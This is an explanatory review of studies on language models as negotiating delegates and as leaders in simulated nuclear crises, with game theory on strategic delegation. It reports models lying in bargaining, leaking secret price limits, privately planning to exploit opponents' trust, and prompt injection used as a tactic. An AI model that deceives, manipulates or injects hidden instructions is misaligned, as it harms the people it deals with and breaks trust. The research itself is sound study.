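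A negotiator should also hold out longer when it has a good alternative and plenty of time. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Rationalis?* with the sale of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People typically settled at $230,000. Each of four small OpenAI models negotiated 100 times against a copy of itself, and two of them typically settled at $225,000, which left the seller with no gain. Sellers often revealed their lowest price early, despite instructions to keep it secret.

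The models also paced their concessions differently from people, who held firm for much of the negotiation and conceded in short bursts. GPT-4.1-mini, as a buyer, conceded slowly and steadily.

When Shah and colleagues changed the two sides' alternatives and deadlines, prices often did not change. With full information about the house, GPT-4.1-nano's typical price was $235,000 whether the buyer was in a strong position or a weak one, and GPT-4o-mini's was $225,000 in both cases. The models even tended to concede more when they were in the stronger position. Tests of four small models are not enough to establish Shah and colleagues' claim that more capable models are no better at adjusting to their bargaining position.

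Anchoring is the best-documented weakness. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* by Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) introduced a set of bargaining games called NegotiationArena, in which GPT-4's final prices had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the seller's opening price. GPT-4 tended to reply with the midpoint of the last two offers, even when this made no sense. When the buyer valued the item at about ten times its production cost, GPT-4, as the buyer, answered the seller's opening price with a higher one in 41% of games.

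Newer models show the same pattern. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) repeated the pricing experiment and found correlations of 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In both studies the models chose their own opening prices, so some of the correlation may arise because a seller with high costs has good reason both to open high and to settle high. Assigning opening prices at random would show how much of the effect is due to the opening price itself.

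### Begging, insults and persistence

Bianchi and colleagues also tested emotional tactics by having GPT-4 bargain against a copy of itself that was told either to beg or to insult and humiliate its opponent. Begging raised payoffs by up to about 20%. In a game where one player started with $100 and the two had to agree on a split or get nothing, the insulting player got more than half in 82% of the games that did not end in a tie. Players without such instructions almost never got more than half. But the insulting player's average payoff stayed at about $49 because more of the talks failed.

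A confused player could also get a better offer. In one game GPT-4 offered an even split, and GPT-3.5 replied with a trade that the rules made impossible. GPT-4 explained the mistake and raised its offer to $60. When GPT-3.5 made another impossible proposal, GPT-4 offered $70. GPT-3.5 wasn't pretending to be irrational, but Bianchi and colleagues point out that an opponent could.

Ríos and colleagues found large gaps between newer models, though they did not repeat the begging and insult tests. When Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed how to split 100 points, it kept an average of 83 against GPT-4.1 mini. This shows that GPT-4.1 mini bargains badly, since Gemini had no strategy designed for it. Opening prices also clustered on round numbers such as 50 regardless of the seller's costs, which would make a seller easier to predict.

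Liu and colleagues more recently tested hostile personalities. They found that existing models acting as buyers often accepted bad offers within the first few turns, revealed their price limits, or broke their budgets to close a deal. The buyer they trained for profit captured more of the available gains than frontier models over ten times its size, and it remained effective against hostile sellers.

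*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) reports that a 2024 study by Schneider and colleagues found that human negotiators can easily exploit models by persisting or by writing manipulative prompts.

### Models that bargain hard

Some models instead concede too little. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tested 13 agents against six types of counterpart. In one sale, GPT-4o-mini's minimum price was about 31 and the buyer's maximum was about 52. GPT-4o-mini opened at 90, refused to move, and ended the talks after a single counteroffer. Other agents held to their opening price but explained it well, or stayed friendly while moving towards the other side's price.

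These styles depended much more on which agent was negotiating than on whom it faced. An opponent may therefore struggle to soften a hard-bargaining model, but find it easy to predict how either a hard or a soft one will negotiate. A few rehearsals with the same model could then help more than general negotiating skill.

The best evidence that models can match trained human negotiators comes from *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-5 negotiated with students finishing an MBA negotiation course. In a property sale where only the price was negotiable, GPT-5, as the buyer, took an average of 60.3% of the available gains across 68 completed deals. In a job negotiation with seven issues, the students took 53.8%, a lead small enough to be due to chance. For the job negotiation, GPT-5 had extra planning software, and the students had just been coached on that kind of problem.

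Zhu and colleagues also had 13 models negotiate with each other. Most models avoided deals worse than walking away at least 99% of the time, and the lowest rate was 95%. The researchers had already screened out models that could not walk away from a hopeless negotiation, so the average model may accept bad deals more often. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* similarly found that more capable models realise more of the available gains and more reliably avoid contracts that leave them worse off than no deal.

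GPT-5.2 was among the models that managed at least 99%, yet it accepted a losing deal in about 13 of 20 games against the opponent built by Wang and colleagues. The two studies used different games, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is very large. One would expect such a gap from a delegate that negotiates well but is exploitable. The business students were skilled, but they had not played hundreds of practice games against GPT-5, so its success against them doesn't show that it would resist an opponent who had.

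The models in PieArena also lied. Gemini 3 Pro's lie rate was about 40%, compared with about 11% for Grok 4. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to win slightly larger shares. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate rose from 23% in negotiations over several issues to 50% in those over price alone. A principal therefore has to consider the bluffs its delegate might make as well as those its delegate might believe.

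However, MIT Sloan (2026) reports that warm and friendly agents consistently did better in a competition between AI negotiators, so aggression isn't always the best approach. It also lists prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to the other model inside a message, among the effective tactics. Wang and colleagues' search similarly produced many false notices.

### Applying the results to brinkmanship

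In most of these games, a failed negotiation leaves each side with nothing or a tolerable alternative, so accepting a loss is always worse than refusing. Giving up too much in a sale is therefore a clear error for a model, although yielding in Chicken may be right.

A more costly failure would also make some of these attacks unprofitable. Wang and colleagues' opponent earned about 60 points from each deal with GPT-5.2 and nothing from the 35% of games that failed. If each failure had cost it 200 points, as disaster does in the Chicken example used earlier, it would have averaged

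0.65 × 60 − 0.35 × 200 = −31,

when an even split would have given it 20. Its attack beats an even split only if failure costs it less than about 55 points. Insults earned GPT-4's opponent no more than ordinary bargaining even when failure was free, so any extra cost would have made them a losing tactic.

GPT-5.2's refusals would therefore have deterred the attack, though its principal would have suffered a large loss if the opponent had attacked anyway. But an opponent searching for the best strategy in a more dangerous game would look for messages that the target almost never refuses. The search found such messages for the other five models, even though they would have lost nothing by refusing.

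A delegate may refuse less often when the stakes are higher, contrary to what the discussion above assumes. When Bianchi and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 split a sum of money, the second player accepted a smaller share as the sum grew. At $10 billion, the first player got almost 79%. Multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves a party's critical risk unchanged, so the second player should have been just as willing to refuse. An opponent might therefore get concessions just by talking about how large the stakes are.

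The models in the house sale made a different mistake: they largely ignored their alternatives and deadlines, which should have determined how long they held out. A delegate with both faults would be overly cautious when the numbers are large but take little account of how much a breakdown would hurt its principal. It is unknown whether current frontier models have both faults, because Bianchi and colleagues tested an old version of GPT-4 and Shah and colleagues tested small models.

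False claims about limits and procedures probably carry over most directly from sales to crises. An opponent in a crisis could invent a budget cap, a deadline or an automatic penalty as easily as one in a sale, and the delegate would have less time to check. Anchoring matters less if the only choice is whether to yield or stand firm, but it could still affect how much a delegate concedes once it has decided to settle.

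Rewarding a delegate for profit during training could make it reckless in brinkmanship. Liu and colleagues gave their buyer a score of zero when talks broke down, which makes sense for someone who can buy the product elsewhere. In brinkmanship, the same score would teach the delegate that disaster does no harm. If conceding also scores zero, the critical-risk formula gives 100%, so the delegate would accept any risk of disaster for a chance of winning. A principal training a delegate this way for a strike or a crisis would have to include the harm from disaster in the reward and make sure that the delegate experienced some disasters during training.

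## Simulated nuclear crises run by language models

Researchers have put language models in charge of countries in simulated nuclear crises, the original setting for brinkmanship. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran wargames between invented nations and found that most of their models escalated, often suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use. The most detailed study since then, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), was a tournament in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played a copy of itself once.

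### How a turn worked

The two countries resemble the superpowers of the early Cold War. Alpha has better technology, more nuclear warheads and a cautious president. Beta has the larger army, and the prompts describe its leader as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks. Alpha is the aggressor in every game. At the start of a turn, each model sees the balance of territory, an estimate of both sides' forces, and a record of what its opponent recently announced and did. The turn then has six steps:

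1. Each model assesses the situation, including how well the opponent's words have matched its actions.
2. It predicts the opponent's next move and rates the risk of misjudging it.
3. It writes a public signal of what it intends to do, which may include a conditional threat.
4. It privately chooses an action from 30 descriptions. The action doesn't have to match the signal.
5. The program reveals both actions and shifts territory towards the side that chose the more forceful one, in proportion to the gap. Fighting also wears down both sides' forces.
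6. If an action was on the nuclear part of the scale, there is a 5–15% chance that an accident makes it one to three steps more forceful. Only the side that had the accident learns that it was one.

Each of the 30 descriptions has a value on a numerical scale that the models aren't shown. Complete surrender is −95, returning to the starting line is 0, and all-out conventional war is 100. A limited nuclear strike is 450, a threat to destroy cities is 850, and an all-out nuclear attack is 1,000. A game ends when one side is 5 points of territory ahead, one side surrenders, both launch an all-out attack in the same turn, or time runs out.

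Neither model sees the other's signal until the turn is over, so a threat can only affect the opponent's later moves. The tournament tests nonbinding signals and reputation, but not precommitment, because the rules give a player no way to remove its own option to back down or to hand the decision to a machine.

### Restraint that opponents could count on

Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit, and twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. The win–loss records below exclude games in which a model played itself.

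| Model | Open-ended games, won–lost | Deadline games, won–lost | Actions that matched the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 50% |

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games, three to Claude and one to Gemini. It issued 241 conditional threats over the whole tournament, against Claude's 34, but rarely backed them up in the open-ended games. In one game, it threatened "appropriate measures" if its opponent used nuclear weapons, but only announced that it was considering using its own. Claude made a limited nuclear strike in the same turn. In its private notes, Claude described GPT-5.2 as a systematic bluffer. GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent would interpret restraint as weakness, but it kept holding back.

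GPT-5.2 looks exploitable. Two copies of it played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling and finished almost level, whereas Claude beat it by a knockout every time. But Claude also won all three of its open-ended games against Gemini, which was far from restrained. Claude may simply have been better at this game, in which case GPT-5.2 lost partly because it was the weaker player, and not only because it was exploitable.

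### What deadlines changed

With a deadline, GPT-5.2 won 75% of its games. The median of its most forceful action in each game rose from 175, which means moving nuclear weapons forward, to 900, which falls between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning.

In one of these games, Claude was 3.98 points ahead with two turns left. GPT-5.2 had failed to follow through on a nuclear threat, which Claude took as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. Claude expected it to go no further than a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won outright. In another game, a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", chose a limited nuclear strike and won. Claude could not respond because the game had ended.

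Gemini made the same mistake as Claude. In a game about the survival of both governments, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns. Gemini predicted a conventional attack on the 19th, but GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 ever planned to exploit its reputation for restraint. This makes little difference to the opponent, because relying on GPT-5.2's past restraint is risky either way.

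The deadline may not fully explain why GPT-5.2 did better in games that had one, because Payne paired deadlines with particular stories. In one deadline scenario, the players are told that the side that hesitates faces annihilation, and in another that all options must be considered. But the minerals scenario has a deadline without such language, and GPT-5.2 won both of its games there. It also held back in earlier rounds that used the annihilation scenario without enforcing the deadline. So the deadline probably mattered, although the evidence is thin. If GPT-5.2's six losses had fallen at random among its 12 games, they would have included all four open-ended games about 3% of the time.

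A later experiment kept the story the same but varied whether players knew the deadline. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) ran 320 games in which players repeatedly chose whether to attack or do nothing. The first attack ended the game, and no game lasted more than ten periods. In two-player games, 65% ended in war when the players didn't know about this limit, and all ended in war when they did. Anthropic's Sonnet stayed at peace in all 20 of its games without a known limit and went to war in all 20 with one.

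The players often explained this by reasoning backwards. In the last period there is no future cooperation to protect, so both should attack. That leaves no reason to hold back in the ninth period either, and the same logic applies to every earlier period. Three quarters of the wars in games with a known end started in the first period. In Payne's tournament, by contrast, half of the deadline games ended within two turns of the deadline. One possible reason for the difference is that waiting was more dangerous in Chupilkin's game, where a player who was attacked while doing nothing got the worst possible result and could not recover.

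Because of that worst result, Chupilkin's game resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma more than Chicken. GPT-5 was the most belligerent of the four models, with 96% of its games ending in war, and it explained one opening attack as a way to avoid the worst payoff. The same reasoning would lead it to yield in Chicken, where the worst payoff comes when both sides stand firm. These attacks are therefore compatible with the high rate of yielding that Cobben and colleagues found in GPT-5.2. A model that tries to avoid the worst payoff could attack or yield, depending on which outcome has that payoff.

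Chupilkin also found that adding a third player raised the share of games that ended in war to 81%, while letting two players exchange public messages lowered it to 43%. The messages reduced mutual attacks from 27 games to 7 out of 80. But they did not protect a player from an untrustworthy opponent, since one side attacked while the other did nothing in 25 games without messages and 27 with them.

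Brinkmanship usually involves a deadline, such as the date a strike begins or a contract expires. A principal who has tested an AI agent only in open-ended talks may therefore have measured the wrong behaviour, and an opponent who rehearses only the early rounds would make the same mistake.

### Reputations built on small stakes

Claude's reputation was also misleading because its actions usually matched its signals only at low levels of escalation. When it chose an action below 200 on the scale, the action matched its signal 84% of the time. Its action was more forceful than its signal 70% of the time between 200 and 500, and 60% of the time above 500. In one case it signalled that it would move nuclear weapons forward and then threatened to destroy cities. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) quotes a private note in which Claude wrote that its opponent probably expected more restraint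 and that a dramatic escalation would exploit this.

Sorting the results by how forceful the action was exaggerates the pattern, because an unusually forceful action is likely to exceed the signal before it. Any model that sometimes departs from its signals would show some of this effect. But over all its turns, Claude still exceeded its signal more often (18% of the time) than it fell short (11%), while GPT-5.2 exceeded its signal 10% of the time and fell short 15%.

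Opponents failed to adjust, even though they could see Claude's record. A delegate could easily make the same error with a supplier, trusting it in a crisis because it had kept its word on small orders. Most of what the delegate knew about the supplier would come from situations in which the supplier had little to gain by lying.

Gemini built a reputation for being unreliable. Its actions matched its signals half the time, and when they didn't, it went further than it had signaled about as often as it held back. It wrote about unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns, compared with 14% for Claude and none for GPT-5.2, and called its reputation "a tool, not just a trait". It won four of its 12 games against other models. That record is poor but not conclusive, since a player with a 50% chance of winning each game would win four or fewer about 19% of the time.

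The prompts also gave Gemini the idea of being unpredictable. The prompt for Beta described its leader as known for keeping adversaries guessing, and Gemini's best-known lines about unpredictability come from games in which it played Beta. Claude wrote something very similar when it played Beta against a copy of itself. Payne replies that each model kept its own style whichever side it played, which suggests that the roles didn't determine everything, but they could still account for much of the talk about unpredictability.

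The roles also allow a rough test, not dependent on Gemini, of whether appearing reckless helps. Alpha's intelligence briefing describes Beta's leader as erratic and dangerously tolerant of risk, so every model playing Beta started with a reputation for recklessness. Beta won eight of the 18 games between different models and Alpha won ten. Alpha was always the aggressor, which may have helped it, and two more wins for Beta would have reversed the result. Still, there is no sign that this reputation gave Beta a large advantage.

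### Threats, concessions and a disaster that hardly counts

Nuclear pressure seldom made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, a category whose lowest level is announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. After moves at the level of a limited nuclear strike or above, they de-escalated only 4 times out of 28. They de-escalated after 27% of conditional threats. The rate was about the same for GPT-5.2's threats (27%) as for Claude's (29%), although opponents had much better reason to believe Claude's.

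These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often models de-escalated after ordinary moves. The threats had a fair amount of effect if models hardly ever de-escalated otherwise, but none if they did so a quarter of the time anyway.

Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and the models chose none of them in about 650 decisions. Their mildest move was a return to the starting line, which they chose 45 times. Payne finds the lack of concessions alarming and suggests that training may have left models able to escalate but not to give in.

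A simpler explanation is the game's rules. A less forceful move loses territory, and a concession can't secure a settlement, as it might in a real negotiation, because the game has no settlements. Some prompts also warn that a player who backs down will lose its allies. The result still shows that a model can be restrained without yielding, since GPT-5.2 avoided escalation for long periods but never offered its opponent anything.

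The scoring barely accounts for disaster, which is the bigger problem for studying brinkmanship. Mutual destruction occurs only if both sides choose an all-out attack in the same turn, and no game ended that way. An all-out attack by one side counts as a very forceful move and gains territory. Threats to destroy cities also gain less territory until one side has made a move at the level of nuclear use, so the scoring favours making such a move.

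To see how much this matters, score a win as 100, a loss as 0 and a disaster as −200, as in the earlier examples. GPT-5.2's six wins and two losses under a deadline then average 75. It launched all-out attacks in two of those wins. If those two games had counted as disasters, its average would have been

(4 × 100 − 2 × 200 + 2 × 0) / 8 = 0,

which is the same as losing all eight. The tougher behaviour that saved GPT-5.2 in the tournament might therefore have been worthless to a principal who had to live through the consequences.

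Accidents turned GPT-5.2's choices into all-out war in both games. It had chosen several limited strikes in one and a final warning in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Payne sees GPT-5.2's choices as evidence of restraint that survived extreme pressure. They also resemble Schelling's example of rocking the boat, because a player who issues a final warning under these rules runs a 5–15% risk of starting a war it hasn't chosen. However, GPT-5.2 won both games, whereas both people drown in Schelling's example.

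Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Although the models were prompted to consider telling their opponents that an escalation had been unintended, none did, and opponents treated accidents as deliberate. Some models saw an advantage in this. After its own accident, Gemini wrote that its opponent now overestimated Gemini's willingness to take risks, and that Gemini would exploit this. Opponents would have had little reason to believe an explanation anyway, because a model could just as easily claim an accident after escalating deliberately.

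### Recklessness or predictability?

The tournament doesn't show that recklessness helps a player win. The most erratic model won the fewest games, and the country with the reckless leader won slightly less often than the other country. Escalation did help, but that is what capable players should be expected to find, because the rules reward the more forceful move and almost never punish both sides for going too far.

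The evidence that predictable restraint leads to defeat is better, although it rests on only four defeats in open-ended games. Predictability alone did not lead to defeat. Claude kept to its signals about as often as GPT-5.2 did, and in 10 of its 14 games its most forceful action was the same threat to destroy cities, but it still won because its opponents usually stopped lower on the scale. In Powell's model, too, a party loses when its opponent knows where it will stop and is prepared to go further.

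Claude's limit could have become a weakness in the same way. An opponent that had rehearsed against Claude would have known that it never went beyond threatening cities, and could have planned to go one step further near the end of the game. The models in the tournament learned about each other only during the game in progress, so these results probably understate what a well-prepared opponent could do.

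### Where the escalation comes from

Other simulations have been much less violent. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame about a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected AI players to escalate. In their first set-up, the players avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. The analysts then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. Nuclear use began only in the third set-up, after the analysts told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

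League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the objective of the game rather than the models' tendencies. They ran each set-up only a few times and don't claim to have settled the question. Their game also differed from Payne's in two ways. Players in the first two set-ups decided their own goals, and they wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario to find out which difference matters.

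Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the texts that models learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and few authors have written about how to stop a war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, but voice their doubts only in private meetings, so those doubts never reach the training data.

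If models escalate because they were trained on a lot of nuclear strategy, they may behave quite differently as delegates renegotiating a supply contract. But if they escalate because someone told them to get their way, the problem applies to almost every delegate, since a principal normally sends one to get something. The third set-up makes the second explanation hard to dismiss, because League and Dawson changed only the objective.

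*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence on both differences that League and Dawson identified. It tests eight models on 151 scenarios, repeating every prompt five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model advises a state on whether to avoid escalation, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear force. Each scenario is a single question with no live opponent.

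Jensen and colleagues let the models reject the menu and write their own recommendation on a sample of these questions. They did so in 19% of escalation answers and 39% of answers on other nuclear topics, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. Of the 40 recommendations the models wrote, 28 were close to what the same model usually chose from the menu, eight were more restrained or cooperative, and four were more forceful. A menu may push models towards escalation a little, but this check gives no reason to think it explains most of the difference between the wargames.

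In the same benchmark, GPT-5.2 chose nuclear options only 4.2 percentage points more often when the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and suggesting a strategic nuclear strike. In Payne's tournament, the share of GPT-5.2's games with a move at the level of nuclear use or above rose from 17% without a deadline to 100% with one. The benchmark measures single answers and the tournament whole games, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the alarming language in the deadline scenarios seems too weak to explain the entire increase.

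Language sometimes has a larger effect. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026), eight models played out a dispute over Greenland. All eight became more escalatory when the prompt presented coercion by the United States as a real possibility. Prompts about international law and Greenland's right to self-determination returned escalation to near its normal level. An opponent who can influence how a delegate understands a dispute may therefore be able to change how hard the delegate bargains, though talk of coercion could easily make it bargain harder.

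*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes AI simulations in which nuclear use was usually limited and most games ended in a stalemate, a pause or further bargaining. But in Payne's tournament every game had a winner, because the side with more territory won when time ran out.

### Rare choices in a long crisis

Jensen and colleagues found that the share of answers in which a model chose a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7, both Chinese models. No model chose a strike in more than 2% of its answers. This seems to contradict the tournament, where 95% of games included a move at the level of nuclear use or above.

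Part of the gap arises because one study reports rates per answer and the other per game. The average game in the tournament lasted about 16 turns, or some 31 choices for the two players. If each choice carried an independent 8% chance of a nuclear threat or strike, 92% of games would include at least one. With a 2% chance of a strike, 47% would include at least one strike. Repetition could explain why nuclear threats were so common in the tournament, but it explains only about half of the nuclear use. Live opponents and rules that reward escalation probably account for much of the rest, and Payne's 95% also includes threats to destroy cities. A principal who sees a delegate make a reckless choice in 2% of single-question tests should still expect such choices fairly often in long crises.

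The models were also inconsistent. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of escalation prompts. This share ranged from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-5.2 at 47%. On 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek, the figure was 42%.

This is an example of a threat that leaves something to chance. If a state let DeepSeek choose its next move, often neither the state nor its opponent would know in advance whether that move would be nuclear. Rehearsal would reveal only the odds of a nuclear move. But randomness protects a delegate only if the odds are right, and nobody chose these odds with the stakes in mind. The opponent might also never learn of them, in which case the state would bear the risk without frightening its opponent.

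Some of the variation is easier to predict. *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), Scale AI's summary of the benchmark, reports that models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear policies. But an opponent could exploit this difference by rehearsing with the real principal's name in the prompt. The language of the prompt can also matter. Jensen and colleagues cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examines whether cultural associations that a model learns from texts in a particular language can strengthen its restraint.

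All three models in Payne's tournament have since been superseded. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, was already out of date when the results appeared, and Jensen and colleagues used its successor, Sonnet 4.5. The GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro models they also used are no longer their developers' newest either. The developer's name is a poor guide to how a newer version will behave. In Payne's open-ended games, OpenAI's model was the most passive and Anthropic's won by escalating, while in Chupilkin's game OpenAI's GPT-5 attacked most and Anthropic's Sonnet least. Both the models and the rules differed, so we can't tell which caused the reversal.

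## Studies of people who choose a delegate or face automated threats

The models in these simulations had no principal who could choose between them or rewrite their orders. A real principal can do both before the bargaining starts, and may gain from what economists call strategic delegation, sending a delegate tougher than itself. Schelling's house buyer did this by sending an agent with no authority to pay more than $16,000.

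Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd applied the idea to firms in 1987. If an owner openly pays a manager for sales as well as profit, the manager will produce more than one paid only for profit. A rival that expects this cuts its own output, so the owner can end up with more profit. When both owners do it, their firms produce more and earn less than if both managers were paid only for profit.

### Delegates tougher than their principals

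In a game of Chicken with the usual payoffs, where a crash is worth −200, a principal can hire a delegate who earns a bonus for never yielding and loses nothing in a crash. An opponent who can read this contract gets 0 by yielding and −200 by refusing, so it yields and the principal gets 100. The principal needs the delegate because it would itself yield to a firm opponent.

A delegate that is only a little tougher may not help. If it scores a crash at −50 instead of −200, it would still rather yield than crash, so the opponent can still win by standing firm. In the mixed equilibrium, the opponent has to stand firm 50% of the time instead of 20% to keep this delegate indifferent, which lowers the principal's average payoff from 40 to 10. Toughness is only sure to help here if the delegate would rather crash than yield.

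If both principals send such a delegate, both lose 200. Suppose each principal chooses between an ordinary delegate and a tough one that never yields, without knowing the other's choice, and the delegates then recognise each other's type. Two ordinary delegates play the mixed equilibrium, worth 40 points to each side, while an ordinary delegate yields to a tough one. The choice of delegate is then also a game of Chicken. In its mixed equilibrium, each principal sends a tough delegate 23% of the time. Disaster occurs in 7.7% of games, compared with 4% when both delegates are ordinary, and each side averages 31 points instead of 40.

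Making delegates' contracts visible to everyone can prevent a crash. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) proved in *Observable Contracts* that, with such contracts, any outcome that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other can become the game's only equilibrium. In Chicken, these outcomes include an even split but also a complete victory for either side, so the theorem doesn't show who should get what.

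### Hidden instructions

These gains depend on the opponent seeing the contract. A principal who secretly orders its delegate never to yield does no better than one with an ordinary delegate who correctly predicts the opponent's choice. If the opponent is going to yield, the ordinary delegate will also stand firm and win. If the opponent is going to stand firm, the ordinary delegate will yield for a payoff of 0, while the secret order leads to −200.

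Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, reached a similar conclusion for a wide class of games. Hidden contracts don't work as precommitments if the principal and agent value money and effort in the same way and everyone knows that some contract would solve the usual problems of managing an agent. A hidden contract can still make a difference when these conditions fail. The conditions may well fail for an AI delegate, because its training can leave it more cautious or more stubborn than its principal wants, regardless of its prompt.

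A contract that the opponent has seen may also change later. *Competing Vertical Structures* (Caillaud, Jullien and Picard, 1995) studies principals who announce a contract publicly but can renegotiate it in secret. Whether the announcement has any effect depends on the game, including how a change in one agent's behaviour affects the other's incentives. The principal of an AI delegate can rewrite its prompt in a minute, without anyone else knowing and without the consent that a human agent would have to give.

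### Nuclear threats with nobody left to back down

The most extreme form of strategic delegation is to hand the decision to a machine that nobody can call off, much like throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken. A leader can make a nuclear threat more believable by putting missiles on alert, making a public vow or giving officers in the field the power to launch. But a person still has to decide to launch, and may choose not to. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Delegating Destruction* that an automated launch system makes the threat more credible by removing that decision.

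*Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a preprint, first reported the three survey experiments in Britain that tested the argument. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, and President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin orders his military to carry out the threat, while in the other, an artificial intelligence system launches automatically if it detects a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

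The first survey stated explicitly that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this wording from the other two because a real system might have an override. The table shows how answers to the automated and ordinary threats differed.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
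| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | Same (about 39%) |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No clear difference | 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of accidental use if NATO does not cross it | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

In the first survey, 20% of people strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when it wasn't, but 42–47% still supported crossing it. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects meaningful but modest.

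The rise in perceived accident risk makes these results harder to interpret. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might encourage the target to back down. But people in the first survey thought automation raised the danger of staying out of Estonia about as much as the danger of intervening. Their answers therefore imply that intervening added about as much danger as it would have under an ordinary threat. The risk of an accident is a reason to comply only if complying gets the machine switched off, as with Schelling's roulette box, and the scenario did not promise this.

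The politicians thought nuclear use equally likely in both versions but were less willing to risk it when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, because nobody can reason with it. In the critical-risk formula, however, this extra doubt should not matter if the average estimate is the same. They also suggest that a politician may find it easier to justify backing down from an unprecedented machine than from another threat by Putin. This fits the theory better, since Schelling thought that giving an opponent an excuse to concede was often useful.

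Each politician read both versions, in random order, whereas members of the public read only one. Having each politician read both gives more precise results from a small group, but it also lets them see what the researchers are comparing. The finding needs repeating before anyone relies on it, because the sample had 117 politicians and only one of three effects was clear.

A survey like this can show how much one change to a story alters people's first reactions, but not what a government would do after days of intelligence briefings, with its own cities at risk. History can't show this either, since there is no record of a state using an automated launch system to coerce another. The Soviet Dead Hand was built for retaliation, and even after it activated, an officer in a bunker would have held the authority to launch.

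In a real crisis, the target would also have to decide whether the machine existed. Schwartz and Horowitz note that a state would be unlikely to share the source code, for fear of revealing a weakness, and would have a strong incentive to bluff. If the target thought the claim had a one-in-three chance of being true, the 12-point increase in the first survey might shrink to about 4 points.

Removing people also removes a protection for the side making the threat. In 1983, a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack to his superiors. Unlike in surveys, the stakes were real. The case shows that a human can stop a disaster that a machine might have started, but one case can't show how often humans would do so.

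### How people instruct a machine

Researchers have also studied how people instruct machines in laboratory and online games with real but very small stakes. *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) compared people who programmed an agent in advance with people who bargained directly. The tickets below were entries in a $30 lottery. The first two rows combine two games, one in which a refusal left both players with nothing and one in which only the player who refused lost anything.

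| | Bargaining directly | Programming an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer, out of 20 tickets | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| Accepted an offer of 2 or 3 tickets | 62% | 39% |
| Reached a deal with a tough buyer | 44% | 23% |
| Points conceded to the tough buyer | 266 | 80 |

People who programmed agents were more generous when making offers and more stubborn when receiving unfair ones. The last two rows come from a negotiation over mobile phones, in which a scripted buyer opened with an offer worth 30 points to the seller, out of a possible 760, and improved it by no more than 30 points a round. Sellers who failed to reach a deal earned nothing, so refusing this buyer probably cost them money. Their stubbornness could have helped them only if the buyer had been able to see it and respond with a better offer, as strategic delegation requires.

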